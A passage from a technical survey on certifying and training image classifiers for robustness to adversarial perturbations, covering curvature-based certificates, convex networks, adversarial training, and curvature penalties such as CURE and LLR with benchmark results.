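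The condition is hard to meet if the norm of the gradient at the input is close to $L$, since knowing the gradient then adds little. It is also harder to meet for large margins, because the curvature term grows with the square of the distance. Quadrupling an already large margin therefore roughly doubles $r$ but quadruples $f/L$. Both certificates are valid, so a program can compute both and report the larger.

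Entesari and colleagues compared the two certificates on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, and the curvature certificate was larger for every test image. They had trained the network with a penalty on its curvature bound, which favours the curvature certificate.

### When the margin is convex

Only downward curvature can shorten the safe distance. If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below $-K_-$, then $K_-$ can replace $K$ in the formula for $r$, however strongly the margin curves upwards. The extreme case is a convex margin, which has no downward curvature at all. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so

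$$f(x+\delta)\ge f+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\ge f-g\|\delta\|,$$

and the certified radius is $f/g$. It needs only the margin and the gradient at the input, and it holds in every norm with the matching dual. In the example with $f=1$ and $g=2$, it is 0.5 instead of 0.449.

A network has a convex output if all the weights after the first layer are non-negative and the activations are convex and never decrease, as with ReLUs. Non-negative weighted sums and such activations keep convex functions convex. The kinks in a ReLU are not a problem here, because a convex function lies above its supporting planes even at a kink.

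The guarantee covers only one of the two classes, because if the margin for class $A$ is convex, the margin for class $B$ is its negative and therefore concave. The lender's curved margin for approvals is concave, so its margin for refusals is convex. A refused applicant at (5, 3) has a refusal margin of 2 and a gradient of length 5, which certifies the refusal up to a distance of 0.4. For the approved applicant at (6, 3), some change within a distance of $f/g=0.2$ is certain to flip the decision. One-sided protection suits problems such as spam or malware detection, where attackers only want to make malicious inputs look harmless.

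Convexity also restricts what the classifier can represent. The inputs at which a convex function is zero or less form a convex set, so the unprotected class can occupy only one convex region. Feature-convex networks, introduced in 2023, relax this restriction by passing the input through a feature map with a known gradient bound $L_\phi$ and then applying the convex network to the result. The certified radius is then $f/(L_\phi g)$, where $g$ is the norm of the gradient with respect to the mapped features.

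### Finding the nearest boundary point exactly

The closed formula uses the margin and gradient at a single point and assumes the worst curvature everywhere else. Singla and Feizi's method also uses the network's actual behaviour at other points. It starts from the problem of finding the nearest point of the decision boundary,

$$\min_{f(x)=0}\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the input to certify. This is generally hard, because the boundary can have any shape. The method therefore drops the requirement that $f(x)=0$ and adds the margin to the objective, multiplied by a number η:

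$$d(\eta)=\min_x\Big[\tfrac12\|x-x_0\|^2+\eta f(x)\Big].$$

The added term is zero at every boundary point, so $d(\eta)$ is at most half the squared distance to the nearest one. Each $\eta$ therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, and the dual problem is to find the best of these bounds by maximising $d(\eta)$.

The bound is valid only if one can find the true minimum over $x$, and the limit on curvature makes this possible. The Hessian of the expression in brackets is $I+\eta\nabla^2f$. If the eigenvalues of $\nabla^2f$ lie between $m<0$ and $M>0$, then those of $I+\eta\nabla^2f$ cannot be negative as long as

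$$-\frac1M\le\eta\le-\frac1m.$$

The expression is then convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global. For an input with a positive margin, the useful values of η are positive, so with $m=-K$ they range from 0 to $1/K$.

If the minimising point at the best η has a margin of exactly zero, it is on the boundary, and half its squared distance from $x_0$ equals the lower bound. No boundary point can be nearer, so the certificate is the exact distance to the boundary. If the margin is still positive when η reaches $1/K$, the distance to the minimising point is a valid radius but may be smaller than the distance to the boundary.

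For the lender's curved margin, η can go up to ½, and the margin at the minimising point reaches zero when η is about 0.037. That point is (5.89, 3.16), at a distance of 0.195. This is the exact distance, which the closed formula slightly underestimated.

Singla and Feizi search for η by repeated halving, with up to 30 values of η and 20 descent steps for each. Stopping the descent early would overestimate the minimum, so a fully rigorous program would also have to bound the remaining error.

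The method was tested on MNIST using fully connected networks with 1,024 units in each hidden layer. When training included a penalty on curvature, the method found the exact nearest boundary point for 44.17% of test images on a two-layer network, 22.59% on a three-layer one and 19.53% on a four-layer one. Without the penalty, the figures were 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

A similar dual problem gives the worst perturbation within a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.5, the method found a provably worst perturbation for every test image on all three penalised networks. This determines whether any perturbation within that radius can make the network prefer a given rival class. The result is consistent with the hardness results for ReLU networks, whose margins have no bound on their curvature.

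### Bounding the curvature of a network

Both certificates need a bound on the Hessian at every input. Singla and Feizi start from an exact formula with one term for each hidden layer:

$$\nabla^2f=\sum_I B_I^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(F_I\odot\sigma''(z_I)\big)\,B_I.$$

The vector $z_I$ contains the inputs to the units of layer $I$, and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the activation. The matrix $B_I$ contains the derivatives of $z_I$ with respect to the network's input, and $F_I$ contains the derivatives of the margin with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. A unit therefore adds a lot of curvature if its activation bends sharply, the margin depends strongly on its output, and its input changes quickly with $x$. The last factor enters twice because $B_I$ appears on both sides of the product.

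With one hidden layer, only $\sigma''(z_I)$ depends on $x$, so one can replace it by its largest or smallest possible value. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of the ReLU whose second derivative is always between 0 and ¼. Suppose that the margin is

$$2\sigma(w_1\cdot x)-3\sigma(w_2\cdot x),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first unit contributes between 0 and 0.5 to the curvature along $w_1$, and the second between −0.75 and 0 along $w_2$, so $M=0.5$ and $m=-0.75$.

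In deeper networks, $B_I$ and $F_I$ also depend on $x$. Singla and Feizi bound $B_I$ by the product of the layers' spectral norms and maximum slopes, and $F_I$ by multiplying the absolute values of the later weights. The bound on $B_I$ is the loose product bound from earlier, and it is squared in the curvature bound.

The bound therefore becomes much looser with depth. Singla and Feizi compared it with the largest curvature they found at test images, using sigmoid networks trained on adversarial examples without a curvature penalty. The bound averaged 72 for two layers, 3,295 for three and 343,582 for four, while the largest measured curvatures averaged 7, 19 and 87. With a small penalty, the four-layer bound fell to 10.2 and the measured curvature to 1.7. Curvature may be higher between the test images, so these comparisons may exaggerate how loose the bound is, but probably not by a factor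 of thousands.

The penalty greatly increases the certified radii. On a four-layer sigmoid network trained without it, the curvature method's average certified radius was 0.0045, compared with 0.195 for CROWN, a verifier that bounds the margin directly. With the penalty, the curvature method's average rose to 1.05 and CROWN's to 0.41.

**ReLU networks.** The gradient of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite $K$ exists. Computing the Hessian at ordinary inputs does not reveal this, because it is zero wherever it exists. For example, take the one-dimensional margin

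$$1-x-10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.1)$$

at $x=0$. With a measured curvature of zero, the formula would give a radius of 1, but the margin reaches zero at about 0.18. Smoothing each ReLU helps only if the corner becomes fairly round. The function $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$ approaches a ReLU as β grows, and its curvature limit, β/4, grows with it.

Singla and Feizi offer two ways around the problem. For a network with one hidden layer, they replace each ReLU with quadratic bounds that hold inside a given ball, which raised the average radius on an ordinary network from 0.50 with CROWN to 0.59. They also prove that randomized smoothing limits curvature. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the eigenvalues of the averaged probability's Hessian lie between $-1/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$ for any base classifier.

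### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Singla and Feizi trained softplus networks on perturbed images with a penalty on the curvature bound, and compared them with two defences that they describe as based on interval bound propagation. The table gives percentages at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, at which every pixel of an MNIST image could change by about 0.056 if all changed equally. For each depth, the table shows the best interval-based result they obtained.

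| Layers | Curvature: unaltered images | Curvature: certified | Interval-based: unaltered images | Interval-based: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68 | 69.79 | 89.49 | 44.96 |
| 3 | 97.43 | 57.78 | 87.77 | 44.74 |
| 4 | 95.60 | 53.19 | 90.17 | 44.66 |

The advantage shrinks from 25 points to less than nine as the networks get deeper. It is also smaller at a radius of 0.5, where the two-layer networks certify 95.5% and 91.4%.

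Part of the advantage probably comes from the choice of norm. Intervals describe a box, which is the shape of an ℓ∞ limit, and Singla and Feizi's overview lists the original version of one of the baselines as an ℓ∞ method. A program can adapt intervals to ℓ2 by computing the exact range of each first-layer unit over the ball. But the bounds for later layers don't account for the fact that pushing one first-layer unit to its extreme uses up the whole ℓ2 perturbation. If 784 units had perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, the corners of the box would be 28 times as far from its center as any allowed perturbation could move the units' values. The results therefore show that curvature bounds suit ℓ2 better than these baselines do, but they don't show a general advantage over interval methods.

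The curvature figures also rule out only one wrong answer per image. By default, Singla and Feizi certify against the class with the second-highest score, but a lower-scoring class can be closer if its margin falls faster. This is probably uncommon. On one two-layer sigmoid network, the average radius was 1.55 against the second-highest-scoring class, 2.00 against a random class and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring class. But averages can't exclude exceptions, so certifying the decision requires the smallest radius over all nine other classes.

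They did apply this restriction equally when they compared their method with randomized smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, their sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers certified 95.6%, 95.0% and 93.4% of images. The best smoothed versions certified 93.8%, 94.0% and 93.7%, so smoothing was slightly ahead with four layers.

On CIFAR-10, their fully connected networks were not accurate enough for a useful comparison. None classified much more than 50% of unaltered images correctly, and the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 26.5%.

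### Passing curvature bounds from layer to layer

Entesari and colleagues replace the formula for the whole Hessian with a rule for combining two functions. Suppose that $p$ feeds into $q$, that each has a gradient bound $L$, and that each has a bound $K$ on how fast its matrix of first derivatives changes. In ℓ2, the combined function then satisfies

$$K_{q\circ p}\le L_qK_p+K_qL_p^2.$$

The first term comes from the bending in $p$, which $q$ can amplify by up to $L_q$. The second comes from the bending in $q$. It contains $L_p$ squared because $p$ can stretch the input's movement by up to $L_p$, which makes the derivatives of $q$ change faster, and the chain rule then multiplies those derivatives by the derivative of $p$, which is also at most $L_p$ in size.

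Applying the rule repeatedly gives a bound for any number of layers. If every layer has $L=2$ and $K=1$, the curvature bound is 6 after two layers, 28 after three and 120 after four. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz with $K=1$, the bound is 2, 3 and 4 at the same depths. Constraining each layer to be 1-Lipschitz therefore also keeps the curvature bound from growing exponentially with depth, because the bound is then the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds.

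The rule applies to convolutions, residual connections and networks with several outputs. It also covers activations whose slope is continuous but has corners, such as the exponential linear unit in its usual form, because it requires only a bound on how fast the slope changes.

Entesari and colleagues tighten the ingredients in two ways:

- To bound the gradient of several layers together, they split an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 into the linear function $z/2$ and a remainder with slopes between −½ and ½. The linear parts of successive layers then multiply as actual matrices, so stretches in different directions no longer count as if they were in the same direction.
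- A certificate compares the gradient at the input only with gradients elsewhere, never with each other. They therefore fix one of the two points at the input, which they call anchoring. The steepest line through two points on the curve of tanh has slope 1 in general, but less than 0.582 if one of the points is at 2.

On a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty, the new bound gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's. Both calculations used Singla and Feizi's dual search, so the difference came from the curvature bound alone.

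Bounding the curvature only within a local region can also increase the certified radius. Singla and Feizi used their first certified radius to define a region, recomputed the curvature bound inside it and repeated this five times. The average radius on an ordinary two-layer sigmoid network rose from 0.50 to 0.58, but a simple extension to deeper networks gained little. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) extends this approach by considering, at each layer, only the slopes that each unit can have within the region.

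Entesari and colleagues also tested their attack certificates on CIFAR-10. One network classified 56.19% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 47.16% at a radius of 36/255. The attack certificates proved that 645 of the 10,000 images had an adversarial example within that radius, so robust accuracy could be at most 49.74%. PGD, an ordinary attack, gave a tighter limit of 48.46%, but it requires a search and the certificates do not.

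### Using the Hessian at the input

The latest work adds one more derivative. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, compute the actual Hessian at the input and bound how fast it can change. Let λ be the size of its most negative eigenvalue, or zero if it has none, and let $T$ be the bound on its rate of change. Written for a margin, their result is

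$$f(x+\delta)\ge f-g\|\delta\|-\tfrac12\lambda\|\delta\|^2-\tfrac16T\|\delta\|^3.$$

This bound is at least as tight as the curvature bound at every distance up to $3(K-\lambda)/T$. In the example with $f=1$, $g=2$ and $K=1$, if $\lambda=0.2$ and $T=0.6$, the certified radius rises from 0.449 to 0.483, and the improvement holds up to a distance of 4. The radius cannot exceed the linear estimate of 0.5, so the gain is large only where the curvature term had reduced the radius a lot.

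Entesari and Fazlyab give the first practical method for computing $T$ in a deep network, again by combining layers. They designed the bound partly for verifiers that split the set of allowed inputs into smaller pieces and bound the function on each. Halving the size of a piece halves the gradient term but divides the cubic remainder by eight, so the estimate quickly becomes accurate. Splitting works best when the input has few dimensions, because halving every side of an $n$-dimensional box produces $2^n$ pieces.

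### Comparison with 1-Lipschitz networks

Entesari and colleagues used three networks in their main experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained one, a 1-Lipschitz network called SLL, with and without a curvature penalty. For the other two, they compared the penalty with CRM, a training method that uses gradient bounds to enlarge certified radii. The table gives percentages at ℓ2 radii.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
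|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.7 million | CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional | 0.7 million | curvature penalty | 61.2 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Fully connected | 4 million | CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected | 4 million | curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| SLL | 1 million | standard for SLL | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| SLL | 1 million | with curvature penalty | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |

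Curvature certificates are competitive for networks of this size. The fully connected network certifies more images than plain SLL at all three radii, though it has four times as many parameters. Adding the penalty to SLL raises certified accuracy by 1.6 points at the smallest radius and 5.1 at the largest, but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 4 points.

The best 1-Lipschitz networks certify many more images. Without generated data, LipNeXt certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, compared with 52.1% for the best network in the table, and 43.3% at 108/255, compared with 31.6%. LipNeXt has 256 million parameters, so we cannot tell from these figures which kind of certificate would do better at equal size.

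Combining the two approaches is an obvious next step, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) already derives Hessian bounds for networks with 1-Lipschitz layers, though for control systems rather than classifiers. For image classifiers, the choice of activation is an obstacle. The absolute values and sorting in the leading 1-Lipschitz designs have kinks, so no finite $K$ exists. An activation that acts on one number at a time and never shrinks the gradient must have a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere. If its slope also changes continuously, it can't switch between these values, so the activation is a straight line, which adds nothing to what the network can represent. A designer who wants a curvature certificate therefore has to let the gradient shrink somewhat in every layer that applies its activation to one number at a time, and this shrinking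 can build up with depth.

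## Training for low curvature, and how it compares with training on attacks

The certified networks in the last two sections gave up some accuracy in exchange for a proof of robustness. Other methods train for robustness without a proof. The most successful is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on inputs perturbed to fool it. In 2018 researchers found that this also reduces the curvature of the loss around each image, and several groups then tried to get the same robustness with less computation by penalising curvature.

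### Fitting the attacked inputs

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss within the allowed perturbations:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The program alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, it runs an attack against the current weights, usually about ten steps of PGD. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their original labels. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

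The attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Melis and colleagues contrast this with training on interval bounds, which minimises an upper bound and so limits the true worst-case loss. Training on attacks can reduce the loss that the attack finds either by making the network robust or by curving its loss surface so that the attack fails. An adversarially trained network therefore has no guarantee of robustness, and one can only measure its robustness with known attacks.

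Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, showed that training on attacks can fail completely when the inner search is too weak. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps at ε = 8/255, then tested it with a much stronger attack that tried every wrong class in turn. Accuracy under this attack was 0.0% after training with one or two steps, 45.91% with four, and 46.14% with sixteen. All the networks classified at least 83% of unaltered images correctly, so the failure could not be detected from ordinary accuracy.

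Larger perturbations make this collapse harder to avoid. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. On CIFAR-100 with a perturbation size of 8/255, the accuracy of N-FGSM, a one-step method, was within about one percentage point of that of ten-step training. At 32/255, N-FGSM had zero accuracy and ten-step training had 4.13%.

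Even a perfect inner search would protect only the training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, trained with ten-step attacks. Its accuracy on attacked test images jumped when the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued. This decline is called robust overfitting. A common remedy is to attack validation images after every epoch and keep the weights that had the highest accuracy on them.

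### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, up from an earlier best of 71.07%. They trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, of which 300 million were distinct images from a generator. A network with 79 million parameters, less than a third the size of an earlier record holder, reached 71.59%.

Comparisons published in 2026 include no figure above 73.71%. The ten CIFAR-10 networks in *Auto-ART* (2026) range from 43.21% to 70.69%, and those in *VanillaBench* (2026) from 27% to 64%. Both leave out the 73.71% network, so they don't show whether anyone has since beaten it. Small networks do much worse. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% for AWP, a well-known variant of adversarial training, on a network about the size of ResNet-18.

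To find out how far more computation could take these methods, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, but $E$ remains. Even with generated images as good as real ones, the fit predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while their largest run took a little over $10^{21}$. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong about the exact ceiling.

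Part of the ceiling seems to come from the benchmark. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%. In 727 of the images, too few of the labellers (the three people and GPT-4) could recognise the original class, and some of these images clearly showed an object of a different class. Excluding all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The study is small, with only three human labellers, all from the same team, but it suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what a tiny photograph shows, in which case a robust classifier should change its decision too.

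### The cost in accuracy on unaltered images

The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* classify between 82% and 94% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.44% for the ordinary reference network. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture, but *VanillaBench* still finds a substantial loss of accuracy when it compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design.

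The accuracy lost to adversarial training depends on the size of the network. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9% to 79.4%, but a much wider network's only from 94.6% to 87.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reaches 93.68%, so large networks and a great deal of generated data recover much of the loss.

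If ordinary networks rely on the features that Ilyas and colleagues called useful but not robust, a robust network should lose some accuracy on unaltered images because it has to do without those features. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, lets the designer choose the balance between robustness and accuracy. It trains the network to classify unaltered images correctly and adds a penalty for how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities. A larger weight on the penalty gives more robustness and usually less accuracy on unaltered images.

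### Penalising the change in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the curvature of the loss. They took an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, and computed the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input at 100 test images. The eigenvalues were much smaller after the extra training.

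The attack results also showed this flattening. At ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points towards a near-worst perturbation, so further steps add little.

To connect curvature with robustness, the researchers assumed that the loss ℓ is exactly quadratic near the input $x$. With two classes, the decision flips when the loss reaches log 2, so let $c=\log2-\ell(x)$. Let $g$ be the length of the loss's gradient at $x$ and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian there, assumed positive. Replacing the margin with $c$ and $K$ with ν in the previous section's formula for the curvature certificate gives a lower bound on the length of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that flips the decision.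 This bound is not a certificate, because ν describes the curvature only at $x$.

Replacing $g$ with the component of the gradient along the most curved direction gives an upper bound on the same length. With $c=0.5$, $g=2$ and $\nu=1$, the lower bound is 0.236. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction of 0.43 before the extra training, which gives an upper bound of 0.459. The average afterwards was 0.90, which gives an upper bound of 0.259, close to the lower bound.

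They then tried to produce the flattening without training on attacks. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over standard Gaussian vectors $z$, and $Hz$ is roughly the change in the gradient over a short step $hz$, divided by $h$. Averaging over many directions would be slow. Since curvature tends to be highest near the direction of the gradient, their method, CURE, uses only the direction $z=\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))$, scaled to length 1, and adds to the loss a multiple of

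$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|^2.$$

A finite step also lets the penalty account for the kinks in a ReLU network, which the Hessian at a single point would miss.

CURE's penalty takes two backward passes through the network per update, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and 20 epochs of training were enough when starting from an ordinary trained network. At ε = 8/255, CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under twenty-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, while adversarial training reached 43.7%. The wider network reached 41.4% with CURE, compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training. CURE lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 81.2% for the ResNet-18 and 83.1% for the wider network.

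### Penalising departures from linearity

CURE compares gradients at two points. Qin and colleagues instead measure how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere in the allowed region:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

If the loss's curvature never exceeds $K$ within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, then γ is at most $\tfrac12K\varepsilon^2$. γ was around 10 in the networks that collapsed after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more.

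A bound on the attacked loss follows in two lines. For any allowed δ, adding and subtracting the first-order term gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)+\big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big].$$

The bracket is at most γ in absolute value, and under an ℓ∞ limit the first term is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$. Therefore

$$\ell(x+\delta)\le\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

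Suppose the loss at a correctly classified image is 0.20, the gradient term is 0.25 and γ is 0.10. The attacked loss is then at most 0.55. Any loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means the true class has probability above one half, so no allowed perturbation can flip this decision. This would be a certificate if γ were known exactly. In practice, γ is estimated by a gradient search, which can miss the maximum just as an attack can.

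Training adds two penalties to the ordinary loss, one on γ and one on the first-order change $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$ at the perturbation where the search found the largest gap. Qin and colleagues call this the local linearity regulariser (LLR). A short search is less risky here than in adversarial training, because the penalty on γ discourages the curvature that would make later searches fail. With two search steps and no penalty on the first-order term, an LLR network kept 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0.0% for two-step adversarial training.

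The table shows Qin and colleagues' results for one wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They trained all four versions themselves, with smooth softplus activations. The weak attack takes twenty signed gradient steps, and the strong one targets each wrong class.

| Training | Unaltered images (%) | Weak attack (%) | Strong attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
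| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 45.4 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| LLR | 86.8 | 54.2 | 51.1 |

Adversarial training is the most accurate under the weak attack, but its accuracy falls by eight points under the strong one, while LLR's falls by three. Qin and colleagues suggest that ordinary adversarial training may mask gradients to some degree. On a deeper network, LLR reached 52.81% accuracy, slightly above the best alternative, a published TRADES network of a different size that reached 52.58% under the same attack.

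LLR's advantage was larger on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, it had 47.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% on unaltered images, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. It needed two search steps instead of thirty, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. These figures cover only 1,000 test images, and the attack that tries every wrong class was too slow to run with 1,000 classes. At ε = 16/255, both methods had about 6% accuracy under attack, and LLR's accuracy on unaltered images was 13 points lower.

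### Penalising the Hessian, and building curvature out of the network

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) penalises the curvature of the margin instead of the loss. For each rival class, the penalty adds the norm of the margin's gradient to a multiple of $\|Hv\|$, where $H$ is now the margin's Hessian and $v$ is the unit vector that $H$ stretches most. The method approximates $v$ with ten steps of gradient ascent. It doesn't need to construct the full Hessian, because computing $Hv$ for a given $v$ takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

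The penalty comes from a bound that requires the largest curvature in a ball around the input. The researchers approximate this maximum with the curvature at the training point, so the result is again not a certificate. They tested the networks with fifty-step PGD from ten random starts. On Fashion-MNIST, the Hessian penalty gave higher accuracy under attack than a gradient penalty alone, but lower accuracy than adversarial training for perturbations up to size 4. On MNIST, all three methods worked well up to that size, and at larger sizes the Hessian penalty was more accurate under attack than the gradient penalty. It is unclear from these two simple datasets whether the advantage would carry over to photographs.

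Both CURE and the Hessian penalty act only at the training points. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, limit curvature everywhere by changing the network's layers. They replace each ReLU with a centred softplus,

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta z}}{2},$$

which approaches a ReLU as β grows and the straight line $z/2$ as β shrinks. Training learns a β for each layer and penalises large values. The convolutions have a spectral norm of 1, and a second penalty limits how much the normalisation layers between them can stretch distances. If both penalties reached zero, the network would be linear.

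The method needs no attack and no extra gradients, and an epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for ordinary training. Some of that extra time may be unnecessary, because when the researchers tried the changes separately, constraining the convolutions did not reduce curvature, and the centred softplus alone reduced it slightly more than all the changes together.

### Whether low curvature is the cause

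Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works mainly because it reduces curvature. CURE's results support this, since it achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on attacked images. But a network with low curvature can still have a margin that falls quickly as the input changes. A linear classifier has no curvature, but if its margin is 1 and the margin's gradient has length 50, the decision boundary is only 0.02 away.

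Srinivas and colleagues took measurements that separate the two effects. They divided the norm of the loss's Hessian by the norm of its gradient, so that multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the result. The table gives averages for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Its last two columns show accuracy under ℓ2 PGD at two radii. The adversarial training used three-step attacks at a radius of 0.1.

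| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Unaltered images (%) | Attack at 0.1 (%) | Attack at 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low-curvature layers | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| Low-curvature layers and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
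| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

Low-curvature layers cut normalised curvature by about three quarters but raised accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1 by only two points, while a gradient penalty raised it by more than 23. Once the gradient was small, lower curvature added 2.3 points at a radius of 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The larger gain at the larger radius fits the theory, in which the gradient's contribution grows in proportion to the distance and the curvature's grows with the square of the distance.

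CURE and the gradient penalty produce almost the same gradient norm and accuracy under attack, which suggests that CURE works largely by shrinking the gradient. The cross-entropy loss can explain why. With two classes, it is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is curved even where the margin $f$ is linear. If the margin's gradient has length $g$ and the true class has probability $p$, the curvature of the loss along that gradient is $p(1-p)g^2$, so penalising the loss's curvature also penalises a steep margin. Similarly, Qin and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the first-order change in the loss, apart from the error of a quadratic approximation.

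The same formula shows that low loss curvature doesn't guarantee robustness. The lender's linear classifier has $g=5$, and if the applicant at (6, 3) should get the loan, the loss there has a curvature of 4.9. Dividing both scores by 5 reduces the curvature to 0.25 without changing any decision or any distance to the boundary. Training discourages this shortcut because the division also raises the ordinary part of the training loss from 0.31 to 0.60. To make both the loss and its curvature small, the network has to widen the margin relative to its gradient.

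Srinivas and colleagues also argue that low curvature is necessary for robustness. But their proof only gives an upper limit on how much the loss can rise, which shows that a small gradient and low curvature are together sufficient. The convex margins in the previous section show that a margin can curve strongly upwards and still be robust.

Training also measures most of these penalties only at particular points, so it can miss changes in the loss between them. Suppose that along CURE's chosen direction the loss rises by $a(1-\cos(2\pi s/h))$ at distance $s$. The gradient along that direction is zero at both the start and $s=h$, so the penalty measures no change in it, but halfway between them the loss is higher by $2a$. LLR would penalise this bump if its search found it. Penalties can also fail to generalise to new images. Srinivas and colleagues report that gradient norms were more than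 ten times as large on test images as on training images, even after training with a gradient penalty. Normalised curvature differed by at most 15%.

### Results under stronger attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked CURE for gradient masking. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. When Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network, its accuracy was 39.76% under their weak attack and 37.57% under their strongest. Better attacks therefore lowered CURE's accuracy by a few points, but it did not collapse as it did for most of the 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined.

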